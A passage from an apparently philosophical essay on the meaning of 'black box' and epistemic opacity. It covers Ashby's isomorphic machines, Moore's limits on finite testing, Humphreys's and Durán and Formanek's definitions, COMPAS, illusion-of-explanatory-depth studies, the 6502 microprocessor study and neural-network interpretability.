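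Neither of them is dealing with a black box under definition 1. A casing keeps the processing unknown only if an observer can't work it out from the evidence available outside. (An observer may also fail to understand an open box, but that is a separate problem.) Under Fields's definition, the warm box would still be black, because the engineer inferred its contents without observing them. That definition concerns access, whereas definition 1 concerns knowledge, and most people would probably say that the engineer knows what is in the box.

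### Relays, wheels and springs

In practice, there is usually no guarantee that only two possibilities exist. According to Ashby, the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that indefinitely many different networks of relays (switches that an electromagnet opens or closes) can produce any given behaviour.

Suppose a network should conduct only when two relays, X and Y, are both on. The obvious design puts two contacts in series, one that closes when X is on and one that closes when Y is on. A second design keeps the X contact but replaces the Y contact with two contacts in parallel, one that closes when Y is on and one that *opens* when X is on. If X is off, the first contact blocks the current. If X is on, the contact that opens with X is open, so current can flow only if Y is on too. The two networks therefore conduct under the same conditions. An engineer could also add any number of extra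 X contacts in series without changing when the network conducts.

An observer with a more detailed record might be able to tell some of these designs apart, as was possible for the circuits with the heat readings. If Y is off and somebody switches X on, one X contact in the second design may close a moment before the other opens, letting a brief pulse of current through. The obvious design has no such pulse. An observer who reads the meter once a second would almost certainly miss the pulse.

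The relay networks consist of the same sort of parts, but Ashby also compares a mechanical device with an electrical one. In the mechanical device, the experimenter turns an axle, which is connected through a spring to a heavy wheel that dips into a trough of liquid. The input $u$ is the position of the axle and the output $v$ is the position of the wheel. In the electrical device, the input $x$ is a voltage applied to a coil, a resistor and a capacitor in series, and the output $y$ is the total current that has passed through a meter.

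The equations explain why these devices can behave alike. A dot over a letter stands for its rate of change and two dots for the rate of change of that rate. If $M$ is the inertia of the wheel, $F$ the friction of the liquid and $S$ the stiffness of the spring, then

$$M\ddot{v} + F\dot{v} + Sv = Su$$

If $L$ is the inductance of the coil, $R$ the resistance and $C$ the capacitance, then

$$L\ddot{y} + R\dot{y} + \frac{y}{C} = x$$

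If $M = 6$, $F = 4$ and $S = 2$ in suitable units, dividing the mechanical equation by 2 gives $3\ddot{v} + 2\dot{v} + v = u$. If the engineer chooses $L = 3$, $R = 2$ and $C = 1$, the electrical equation becomes $3\ddot{y} + 2\dot{y} + y = x$, which is the same equation with different letters. If both devices start from rest and receive the same inputs, their dials will always agree. Ashby says that if the middle of each device were covered, an infinite number of tests would not tell them apart.

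Engineers use this match between machine and circuit when the machine is too heavy to test conveniently or does not exist yet. They build the circuit and read the answer from it. Ashby warns that the match may hold only over a certain range. If the experimenter turns the axle far enough, the spring will bend out of shape or snap, and there is no reason to expect the circuit to fail at the same reading.

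Ashby calls two machines isomorphic if a one-to-one relabelling of the states of one, including its inputs and outputs, turns its canonical representation into the other's. He says that an experimenter who has the canonical representation has identified the mechanism "up to an isomorphism", meaning that the experimenter knows the pattern in which the states follow one another but not whether a wheel or a coil produces it.

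Whether the parts of a box affect each other can even depend on the choice of dials. For example, a box might have two dials that swap readings at every step, so that 7 and 3 become 3 and 7, then 7 and 3 again. Each dial's next reading depends entirely on the other dial. If a device displays the sum and difference of the two readings, the sum stays at 10 and the difference alternates between 4 and −4. Each of these values depends only on its own previous value, so an observer who had seen nothing else might conclude that the box contains two unconnected parts.

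Ashby gives a more complicated pair of systems that uses the same sums and differences. He points out that taking them requires attaching further apparatus to the box, not just renaming the dials. So the observer with the original dials and the observer with the new ones can each be right about how their own readings depend on one another, but it would be a mistake to treat either pattern as a diagram of the parts inside.

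### The 1,001st press

The two circuits give the same voltage however many loads the engineer tries. Boxes that do behave differently pose another difficulty, because an experimenter has to stop testing at some point. The American mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956, in Fields's restatement, that a finite number of observations cannot determine a black box's machine table, the complete list of its possible transitions from input to output.

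A box with one button and one lamp illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the lamp has flashed at each of the first 1,000 presses. The box may contain a machine that flashes at every press, or one that counts the presses and stays dark at the 1,001st, since both would have produced the same protocol. If the experimenter presses the button once more and the lamp flashes, she has ruled out that counter, but not one that stays dark at the 1,002nd press. However long the protocol is, somebody can always describe a machine that fits all of it and then does something else.

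This is largely a general doubt about learning from experience. Fields compares models of a black box to scientific hypotheses as the philosopher Karl Popper understood them, which the next observation may refute. A simple hypothesis may still be the sensible one to hold. The worry is also practical, because many real devices contain counters or clocks. An alarm clock is silent all night and rings at seven, and the trial version of a program may work for thirty days and then stop.

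If the experimenter opens the box and finds a battery, a switch, a lamp and some wire, she has a good reason to expect a flash at the 1,001st press. She could not have got that reason from the protocol.

A known limit on the number of states would also help. A machine's state is everything about its present condition that affects what it will do next. A machine that flashes 1,000 times and then stays dark needs at least 1,001 states, since it must be in a different one before each press. If the experimenter knows that the box is determinate, that it has at most 1,000 states, and that nothing except the button acts on it, then after seeing it flash on 1,000 presses she can be certain that it will always flash when somebody presses the button. Counting the start, there have been 1,001 occasions on which the box was in some state, so it must have been in at least one state twice. From then on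 it can only repeat what it did between those two occasions, when it flashed at every press.

When the machine has several buttons, the experimenter needs further assumptions. Moore showed that a finite experiment can recover the machine table if the number of states has a known limit, inputs can take the machine from any state to any other, and no smaller machine would behave in the same way.

The assumption about getting from one state to another rules out boxes that a single test can change permanently. Ashby mentions a new type of enemy mine, which may explode when investigated. No input can then restore its unexploded state. An animal that learns raises a milder form of the same problem, because it can't become untrained again. A psychologist studying the species rather than the individual can avoid this by using another untrained animal.

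Even under these assumptions, the experiment may be very long. A lock with a four-digit code may need only five states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from none to four. But there are 10,000 possible codes, and an experimenter who knows that the lock has five states may still have to try them all to find the one that opens it. Even if she recovers the machine table, she will not know how the lock is wired, because Shannon's result still applies.

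The experimenter cannot get the limit on the number of states from the protocol, because a machine with more states could always have produced the same record. She has to get it from another source, such as the designer or her experience of similar boxes, which makes it "borrowed" knowledge in Ashby's sense.

Software testers make a different assumption, that most failures come from a single parameter or an interaction between two. According to IEEE, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found this to be the case. A program with ten on-off settings has 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of every pair of settings. IEEE cites results in which such methods detected about as many faults as exhaustive testing, with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. They could easily miss a fault that appears only when seven particular settings are all on.

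## To whom must a black box be opaque?

Definition 1 applies when understanding of the internal processing is missing, but it does not specify whose understanding. The commenter therefore contrasts the human mind, as an absolute black box, with a car or TCP/IP, as relative ones. Other people presumably have the information about the car and TCP/IP that the current user lacks.

It is less clear who those other people are. A car's driver does not have the complete information, but neither does her mechanic, who has never seen the program that controls the fuel injection. The engineer who wrote that program may know nothing about the airbags. If nobody knows everything about the car, it is hard to say how the car differs from the mind.

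### Opacity to an agent at a time

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines opacity relative to an agent. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a given time if it has even one epistemically relevant element that X does not know at that time. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) Relevance depends partly on the agent. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a step to see why the theorem is true, while another finds the same step too trivial to include. Requiring knowledge of every relevant element is strict, but the definition makes clear who has to meet that standard.

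Whether something is opaque to a person can also change over time. A programmer who returns to her own code after ten years may be unable to follow it, even though she understood it when she wrote it and the code hasn't changed since.

Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He has in mind computer simulations, such as those that predict how a weather system will develop. He says most simulations involve computations too fast and complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce or understand in practice.

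The commenter's "absolute" is weaker than this, because it requires only that nobody has the complete information now. Before Hopkins discovered the importance of vitamins, nobody could explain why rats on apparently identical diets fared differently. The effect of the diets was opaque to everyone, but nothing about human nature prevented people from finding the explanation. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are opaque. They attribute this to the limits of current understanding, so this opacity may also prove temporary.

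Essential opacity is still relative to an agent, despite its name. A calculation that no human can follow may be easy for a second computer to check. Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that any computing system is opaque only to particular agents, never in itself. Calling a system absolutely opaque therefore means claiming that it is opaque to every agent.

### Knowing the whole and knowing the parts

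The following notation distinguishes these claims. Let $K(x,e)$ mean that agent $x$ knows element $e$ at the time in question, where $e$ is any element relevant to the question someone is asking. $\forall$ means "for every", $\exists$ means "there is at least one", $\neg$ means "not", and $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that". Let $u$ be the current user and $N$ a kind of agent, such as human beings.

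| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| This user does not know the whole | $\exists e\; \neg K(u,e)$ |
| Nobody knows the whole | $\forall x\, \exists e\; \neg K(x,e)$ |
| There is a part that nobody knows | $\exists e\, \forall x\; \neg K(x,e)$ |
| No agent of kind $N$ can know the whole | $\forall x \in N\; \neg \Diamond\, \forall e\; K(x,e)$ |

"Nobody knows the whole" and "there is a part that nobody knows" differ only in the order of two signs, but they describe different situations. Suppose a lock has three relevant parts, the spindle, the lever and the spring. Ann knows how the spindle and the lever work, Ben knows about the lever and the spring, and nobody else knows anything about the lock. Neither of them knows the whole, yet between them they know every part:

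$$\forall x\, \exists e\; \neg K(x,e) \quad \text{and} \quad \forall e\, \exists x\; K(x,e)$$

Ann and Ben can end their ignorance by talking for five minutes. The engineers who built a car can't do this so easily, because each would have to learn several other people's professions. Humphreys mentions a similar division of labour within groups in science and mathematics, where no one person understands all of the work. He thinks the opacity of simulations has very different sources.

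The car probably fits this description if the relevant elements are everything the manufacturer needs to know to build it, because no one person knows all of them, but experts in each part know some. For a narrower question, such as why pressing the brake pedal slows the wheels, a single mechanic may know every relevant element.

TCP/IP is a simpler case. It is a set of published rules, and a specialist could know all of them, so it is opaque only to people who have not studied it. (The state of every machine that handles a message on its way across the internet is another matter. Probably nobody knows that.)

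Zednik compares black boxes to minds, noting that we still do not know exactly why humans and other biological cognizers do what they do, or how they work. Whether the mind is also essentially opaque to human beings is an open question. Our present ignorance does not show that it is, because someone would also have to identify what in human nature prevents us from understanding it.

If "absolute" means only that nobody has the complete information, both the mind and the car may qualify. The commenter probably meant something narrower, a gap that no existing expert can fill. In that sense, only the mind is an absolute black box, as the commenter claimed.

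Even this depends on what counts as a part. The interaction between the fuel program and the gearbox affects how the car runs, but neither of the two departments involved may be responsible for it. In that case, nobody understands the interaction, even though every component has an expert.

Whether something is opaque also depends on whether a group can be an agent. If a manufacturer counts as one, a car may be transparent to the firm that made it but opaque to each of its employees. This view is somewhat plausible, since the firm can often send a question to the engineer who knows the answer. It is less plausible for questions that need several engineers' knowledge at once, unless somebody can combine their answers.

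### Having the steps and checking them

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask what an agent has to do to know the elements of a process. They want to know whether scientists may trust simulation results, so they treat the relevant elements as the steps of a justification, the reasoning that leads from the starting assumptions to the result.

An agent might fail to know these steps because she lacks access to them. For example, the computer may produce and discard them too fast for her to see, or there may be more of them than she can remember. She might also have access to every step but be unable to survey them, that is, to check that each one follows the rules. Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if it is finite in length and the agent can check it in a finite time, though how long is too long depends on the agent.

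Their example of a transparent process is a program that only displays the words "hello world". Someone who knows the computer's basic circuits can justify every step of it. She does not have to think through the workings of a half-adder (a circuit that adds two binary digits) each time the program uses one, because she already understands them.

Longer programs soon become impossible for her to check. A computer that performs a billion steps a second completes 3.6 trillion in an hour. Checking a complete printout at one step a second, without sleeping, would take her about 114,000 years. Eight billion people sharing the printout could finish in seven and a half minutes, but each would know only a tiny part of the calculation. The fastest supercomputers perform roughly a billion times as many steps, and checking an hour of their work would take the same eight billion people over 14,000 years,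 so Humphreys's claim about groups holds for these machines.

Durán and Formanek's final definition should say "or" where it says "and". It calls a process opaque to an agent who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all of the steps. Taken literally, this means the agent must lack both access and the ability to survey the steps, so the process would not be opaque to the woman with the printout. They clearly don't intend this, since they present lack of access and inability to check as separate ways of failing to know the steps.

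With that correction, most verdicts stay the same. The long calculation is opaque because nobody can survey it, and the sealed bomb-sight is opaque to the tester because she has no access to the inside. But the verdict can change for someone who could find out how a system works but hasn't. A driver who owns a complete, readable workshop manual but has never opened it does not know how the gearbox works, so Humphreys's definition makes it opaque to her. Yet she has access to the explanation and could work through it in a few weeks. If that is enough for her to be able to survey it, the gearbox is already transparent to her, which can't be right.

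Durán and Formanek could reply that "can" means what she can do today, with the training she already has. That reply helps if the manual is difficult, but not if it is easy and she has never looked at it. It seems better to keep Humphreys's "does not know" in the definition and use access and surveyability to explain why somebody does not know. The idea of a justification also suits calculations better than cars, because a calculation can justify a belief about its result, while a gearbox only turns the wheels.

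The word "impossible" in the definition of essential opacity also needs interpreting. Checking 3.6 trillion steps by hand is logically possible, so if "impossible" meant logically impossible, the calculation would not be essentially opaque to anybody. Durán and Formanek instead ask what human beings can do with finite time, space and mental capacity. This agrees with Humphreys, who insists on considering what people can do in practice. Zednik infers that if what is possible depends on an agent's time, money and computing power, better methods of analysis can make possible some things that were previously impossible.

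Essential opacity may therefore be less permanent than the name suggests. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion takes almost a trillion separate additions, and somebody who checked one every second would need more than 31,000 years. But the sum of the numbers from 1 to $n$ is

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

which gives 500,000,000,000,500,000,000,000 in one line. The long addition is as tedious as ever, but nobody has to follow it in order to justify the total. Humphreys says something similar about simulations. If mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by brute calculation, the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear.

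### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

People can fail to understand the same system for different reasons. Doboszewski and Elder report three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, identified in 2016: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity.

Secrecy can make even a very simple rule opaque. In an invented example, a court uses a score that adds two points for each previous arrest and five points if the defendant is under 25. A 22-year-old with two arrests scores 9. If he knows the rule, he can see that more than half of his score comes from his age and will disappear when he turns 25. If the maker keeps the rule secret, the defendant knows what went in and what came out, but not how one led to the other. The score is then a black box to him under definition 1.

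A real case is COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts use to estimate how likely somebody is to reoffend. According to Doboszewski and Elder, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin discussed in 2019 how a model can be a black box either because it is too complex for anyone to follow or because it is proprietary, meaning its owner restricts access. They class COMPAS as proprietary and say its documentation indicates that complexity is not the problem. So COMPAS is opaque to the defendant but presumably not to the company that made it.

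Publishing the code would end the company's secrecy, but a defendant who cannot read code would be no better off until someone explained it to him. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, make the general point that disclosing an algorithm's code does not guarantee that the public will find it intelligible. Training would help this defendant, but not much if the rule had a billion interacting terms. In that case, the company's own programmers might be unable to follow it either.

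Secrecy and lack of training therefore usually produce relative opacity, since somebody else has the knowledge. Scale can make a system opaque to everyone, and Doboszewski and Elder concentrate on it because it affects all users equally. The sources can also occur together, so a system may still be opaque to everyone after the secrecy is removed.

These differences are easy to miss when a definition uses the word "we". Longo and Kudina quote Frank Pasquale, the legal scholar who popularised the term for algorithms in 2015, describing systems whose inputs and outputs we can observe, although "we cannot tell how one becomes the other". For COMPAS, "we" includes the defendant but not the maker, while for a large enough simulation it may include everybody.

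### Different people, different questions

Someone without access to a system's inner workings may still know enough about it for her purposes. Longo and Kudina mention ride-hailing drivers who work out how to exploit higher fares at busy times, although they have never seen the algorithm that sets them. These drivers may know better than the programmer where to wait for the next passenger.

Zednik develops this idea with the example of a bank that uses a computer system to estimate the risk of lending to an applicant. The system has learned from the records of previous borrowers, and it works from details such as income, date of birth and home address. Following an earlier classification by Tomsett and colleagues, Zednik distinguishes six roles, which need different knowledge:

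- The *operator*, such as a bank teller, has to know how to enter the data, for example that a date of birth goes in with the year first.
- The *executor*, who decides on the loan, has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk.
- The *decision-subject*, who is the applicant, may want to know which facts about her led to a refusal.
- The *data-subjects*, whose records the system learned from, may want to know what personal information it contains.
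- The *examiner*, such as a regulator, has to find out whether the system associates a foreign place of birth with high risk.
- The *creator*, who maintains the system, has to know which internal variables to change when it goes wrong.

Only the creator clearly has to look inside the black box. The teller's problem concerns the input, and the executor's concerns the meaning of the output. Definition 1 assumes that both the input and output are known, so Zednik's notion of opacity is wider. An examiner might learn what she needs by comparing pairs of applications that differ only in place of birth, without studying any internal variables.

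Knowing more about a system's internals does not always make it less opaque, either. The creator of a bank's loan system can know every number it has learned and still be unable to say why it refused a particular applicant. If it refuses her own application, she may be as puzzled as any other customer. When we call the system opaque to her, we therefore have to specify which question she is asking.

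### Misjudging one's own understanding

People seem to be rather poor judges of whether a system is a black box to them, so asking them may be unreliable, even though it is the obvious test if opacity is relative.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. Next they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

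The participants claimed less understanding after trying to explain the items than they had before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capital cities, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies have repeated the result. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. (In a preregistered study, researchers record their plan before they collect the data.)

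People's ratings of their own understanding can fall without their having discovered a particular gap in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 participants. In the first, people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one of them, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell both for the device they had explained and for devices they had not. In another comparison, people claimed to know less about how snow forms after trying to explain a zip.

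People who fail to explain how a zip works learn nothing about how well they understand snow, so part of the fall in their ratings may be a general loss of confidence. People also tend to give lower ratings the second time they answer a question, even if nothing has happened in between. Meyers and colleagues therefore added a group who explained nothing to their second and third experiments, and they still concluded that explaining one thing lowers the ratings of others. The result supports the view that people start out overconfident, but it casts doubt on using the size of the fall to measure how little they know about any one device.

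A test of what people know avoids this difficulty. Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, published such a test in 2006, using bicycles, which have no casing to hide the mechanism. She gave people a sketch of an incomplete bicycle and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. They also had to pick the correct position of each part from four pictures, so that poor drawing would not count against them. Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair the bicycle, such as a chain that ran around both wheels and would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

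| Group | Number of people | Made an error in the drawing | Chose a wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle to copy | 58 | 16% | 12% |

The hint about how bicycles work did not help. The group that received it had a higher error rate, which Lawson attributed largely to its different mix of men and women. Almost all of the participants who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride. The first group rated their knowledge at an average of 4.6 on a 7-point scale before the test and 4.5 afterwards. Those who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer errors, but the correlation was only moderate.

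The low error rate among people with a bicycle in front of them suggests that much of the problem was memory. It also fits Humphreys's reference to a time, because for many of the people who made mistakes, the bicycle was opaque while they sat in a room without one, and a minute spent looking at one would have changed that. They had complete access to bicycles for most of their lives. Like the unopened manual, this is a reason to define relative opacity by what somebody knows rather than by what she could easily find out.

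Part of the overconfidence may come from ambiguity in the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions. Someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know what to press, not how radio waves carry music. If she says she understands the speaker, she may be right about how to use it, and wrong only if the listener takes her to mean the mechanism. In Zednik's terms, she has the operator's knowledge but not the creator's.

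People may also confuse their own knowledge with other people's. Meyers and colleagues mention a proposal by Rabb and others (2019) that people mistake access to knowledge, such as through a phone with an internet connection, for having the knowledge themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* likewise suggests that people may believe they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. If this is right, a driver may say she understands her car partly because she knows that mechanics do. Her evidence supports $\exists x\; K(x,e)$, the claim that somebody knows how a given part works, but she takes it as evidence for $K(u,e)$, the claim that she does. She is more likely to notice the difference if someone asks her to draw the gearbox.

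## How much must one understand before a system is no longer a black box?

Someone who claims to know the inside of a system may mean that she can look at its parts, that she knows what rule it computes, that she can predict what it will do, or that she can explain why it does it. She may well have one of these without the others. The commenter's last question was how much understanding it takes before something stops being a black box, and in asking it the commenter treats understanding as a single quantity.

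### Access, rule, prediction and explanation

Suppose a program takes two whole numbers and repeatedly replaces the larger with the difference between them. When the numbers are equal, it stops and displays that number. Starting from 48 and 18, the program gets 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6, so it displays 6.

Although a reader has access to the whole program here, she could carry out its steps without noticing that it finds the largest number that divides both original numbers. Someone with a pocket calculator is in the opposite position, since he knows that it adds but has never seen inside it.

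Knowing a system's rule may not be enough to predict its behavior. Someone who writes the halving-and-tripling program knows its rule completely but is still likely to be surprised that it takes 111 steps to get from 27 to 1.

A model can predict an outcome without explaining it. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, discusses Ray Fair's 1978 model, which suggests that the party in power will win re-election if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but later political scientists would not accept it as a satisfying theory until someone had clarified the process behind it. A forecaster could do quite well with the model without knowing whether voters re-elect the party because they think its ministers are competent or because a strong economy puts them in a good mood.

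Someone who can explain a system's behavior does not necessarily understand it in every other way. A geologist can explain an earthquake by the sudden slip of a fault, although she could not have predicted the day it happened.

Of the four, explanation seems closest to what definition 1 means by "understanding". The reader who carried out the subtractions without seeing their point had access to the program and could work out every output in advance, but it would be odd to say that she understood the program.

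### A chip with nothing hidden

Someone with access to a program of four short instructions may be able to explain it after a minute's thought. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried to explain a much larger system, the MOS 6502 chip that powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They studied it with the methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

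A group called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of 3,510 transistors, the chip's tiny switches. The group also wrote a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording could therefore observe everything and interfere with any part.

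They used the simulator to run the first ten seconds of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games.

Jonas and Kording also had a correct description of how their system works, which neuroscientists lack. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that the instruction needs. If the instruction is to add, the arithmetic unit adds the contents of two registers (small internal stores) and saves the result. Each part can be broken down further. The adder, for example, is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this description, and Jonas and Kording asked how close each method came to it.

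The researchers began with the chip's wiring. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three of the registers into types according to their connections. Some of the groups made sense, such as one whose transistors hold a stored value in time with the chip's clock. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups fell far short of explaining how it works.

Next they damaged the chip, as a neuroscientist might study a patient with a brain injury. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. For another 200 it stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

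Some transistors in the last group belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, which the opening of one game happened to need. A researcher who did not know the chip might wrongly call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Similarly, breaking the Z key on a typewriter ruins an article about zebras and leaves one about lions unharmed, although the key is used for every word containing a Z.

The recordings were similarly misleading. Neuroscientists often look for cells that respond most to a particular stimulus, so Jonas and Kording compared the brightness of the latest dot on the screen with how often each transistor switched on. A few transistors switched on much more often at some brightness levels than at others. Jonas and Kording displayed five of these, knowing that none was directly related to the dot's brightness. The pattern probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

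When they averaged the activity in different regions of the chip, they found rhythms much like those in recordings from real brains. The rhythms were by-products of the computation and were little help in tracing the flow of information. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were barely correlated, yet assuming that the transistors were independent gave very poor predictions of how many would switch on together. Researchers have found the same pattern in neurons and have often hoped to use it to learn how the cells interact.

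"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used Granger causality to find which regions of a chip influence which others. The method tests whether one region's past activity improves a prediction of another region's activity beyond what the second region's own past provides. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But when the chip ran the game Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The researchers could tell which findings to believe because they had the chip's design, which would have been much harder with only the recordings.

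In their last analysis, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six combined signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but again they explain little about how it processes information. The match also depended on prior knowledge, because they compared the six signals with 25 whose purposes they already knew. They chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results.

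Jonas and Kording had complete access and, in the simulator, almost perfect prediction, but they judged that their results still fell well short of a satisfying understanding.

Many neuroscientists disliked the comparison. *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (Science News, 2016) reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some listeners accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Unlike a microprocessor, a brain can respond differently to the same situation, has spare circuits that compensate for damage, rewires itself as it learns, and has no separate software. He saw no reason to expect methods for studying one to work on the other. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic, saying the work put into words something most thoughtful people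 in the field already believed.

These objections concern what we can learn about brains from the chip. They matter much less here, because one system that someone can inspect completely and still not understand is enough to show that access and understanding are different.

A more relevant limitation is that the study tested a particular set of methods, which Jonas and Kording say they used naively. They think lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have looked for an adder if they had known processors contain them. An electrical engineer with the same wiring diagram would surely have got further. So complete access can lead to understanding, but one also needs some idea of what to look for.

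### Transparent in one way and opaque in another

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge of a computer program's inner workings. She considers only the opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access, leaving aside secrecy and lack of training.

- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, an algorithm being a method described apart from any particular code.
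- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries it out.
- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

Suppose someone knows that the program above finds greatest common divisors by repeated subtraction, and understands every line of the code that implements it. The program displays 3 for what she believes were 48 and 18, although the answer for those numbers is 6. The algorithm and the code are both correct, but a colleague had typed 81 instead of 18, and she could discover that only from the record of that run.

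Creel gives the example of telescopes that hang from balloons. Cosmic rays can flip bits stored in their electronics and corrupt the data, and reading the code would not show which bits had changed.

Large climate models often lack functional transparency. Programmers build them by joining smaller models of oceans, ice, clouds and so on, and make the combination work with local fixes that have no basis in theory. These fixes can change what the model computes, even when it appears to follow a tidy algorithm.

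Creel uses these distinctions against Humphreys, who suggested in an earlier book that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. She replies that speed isn't the problem, since a programmer can examine the steps afterwards in the logs. Nearly any program can be broken down into steps, and a person who has followed all of them may still not know how they combine to produce the result. Following one path through a program shows even less, since a run that stops immediately with an error message is easy to follow but does little to make the rest of the program transparent.

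She also claims that each kind of transparency can exist without the others. This is convincing for run transparency, but less so for the other two. Knowing how some code carries out an algorithm seems to require knowing which algorithm it is. She shows that people can trace the steps without knowing the algorithm, but by her own account that is not enough for structural transparency.

### A neural network with published weights

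An artificial neural network can be hard to explain even when all its parts are visible. It passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on a result. Developers choose the general design, but a learning procedure usually sets the weights.

Here is a very small one. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are two units in the middle, and $y$ is the output:

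$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$
$$y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A staircase light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom works this way. We can also say what the middle units do. $h_1$ counts the switches that are up, and $h_2$ becomes active only if both are up.

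A person needs to know that this network counts the switches and corrects for the case in which both are up. The weights alone do not show this. Doubling both weights leading into $h_1$ and halving the weight leading out of it changes the numbers but not the output in any row.

Nobody can write out the table for a larger network. A 10-by-10 black-and-white image has 100 inputs, so the table would have about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ rows. According to Creel, someone with the weights could still predict how the network will classify a new image by tracing the responses of thousands of units, but would not know why it classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed. Creel concludes that such a network lacks functional transparency.

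Zednik suggests that the weights may be the wrong thing to study, because many networks learn to represent abstract properties of their surroundings, and these representations do not correspond neatly to individual weights. The representations probably matter more for explaining what a network does than even a complete list of its weights.

A network with published weights is a white box in terms of access, because anyone can inspect it. It is also a black box under definition 1, which is about understanding, because its inputs and outputs are known but nobody understands the processing.

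Understanding a network can mean understanding *how* it learns or *what* it learns. According to Doboszewski and Elder's summary, the philosopher Florian Boge described this in 2022 as a distinction between two kinds of opacity. Suppose a fruit grower trains a network to pick out ripe pears in photographs, but all the ripe pears were in blue crates and the network has learned to recognise blue crates instead. An engineer could replay every adjustment to the weights during training and never notice the mistake. The grower could discover it in a few minutes by photographing unripe pears in a blue crate, while knowing nothing about the training procedure.

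Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the computations inside trained networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that they can observe everything, measure it very precisely and run any experiment they want very quickly. Even so, most work up to then had been on small or toy models, and methods that worked on larger ones had often produced results that were easy to misinterpret.

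The difficulty remained in November 2025. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the methods were still largely limited to small or simplified models, and finding the circuits inside a network took specialists a great deal of manual work. The methods had seen little use outside research. The review also warns that a narrow focus can produce "cherry-picked" successes.

Researchers who study neural networks also have no equivalent of the textbook description of the 6502. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) raises the question of how to verify that a method has succeeded when nobody knows the right answer. It suggests that trying the methods may at least force researchers to define "understanding" more explicitly.

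### A threshold or a scale?

If "black box" is a yes-or-no term, it needs a threshold. Definition 5 sets it at full understanding. Humphreys's definition of opacity is almost as strict because one unknown relevant element makes a system opaque, and very few systems would meet either standard.

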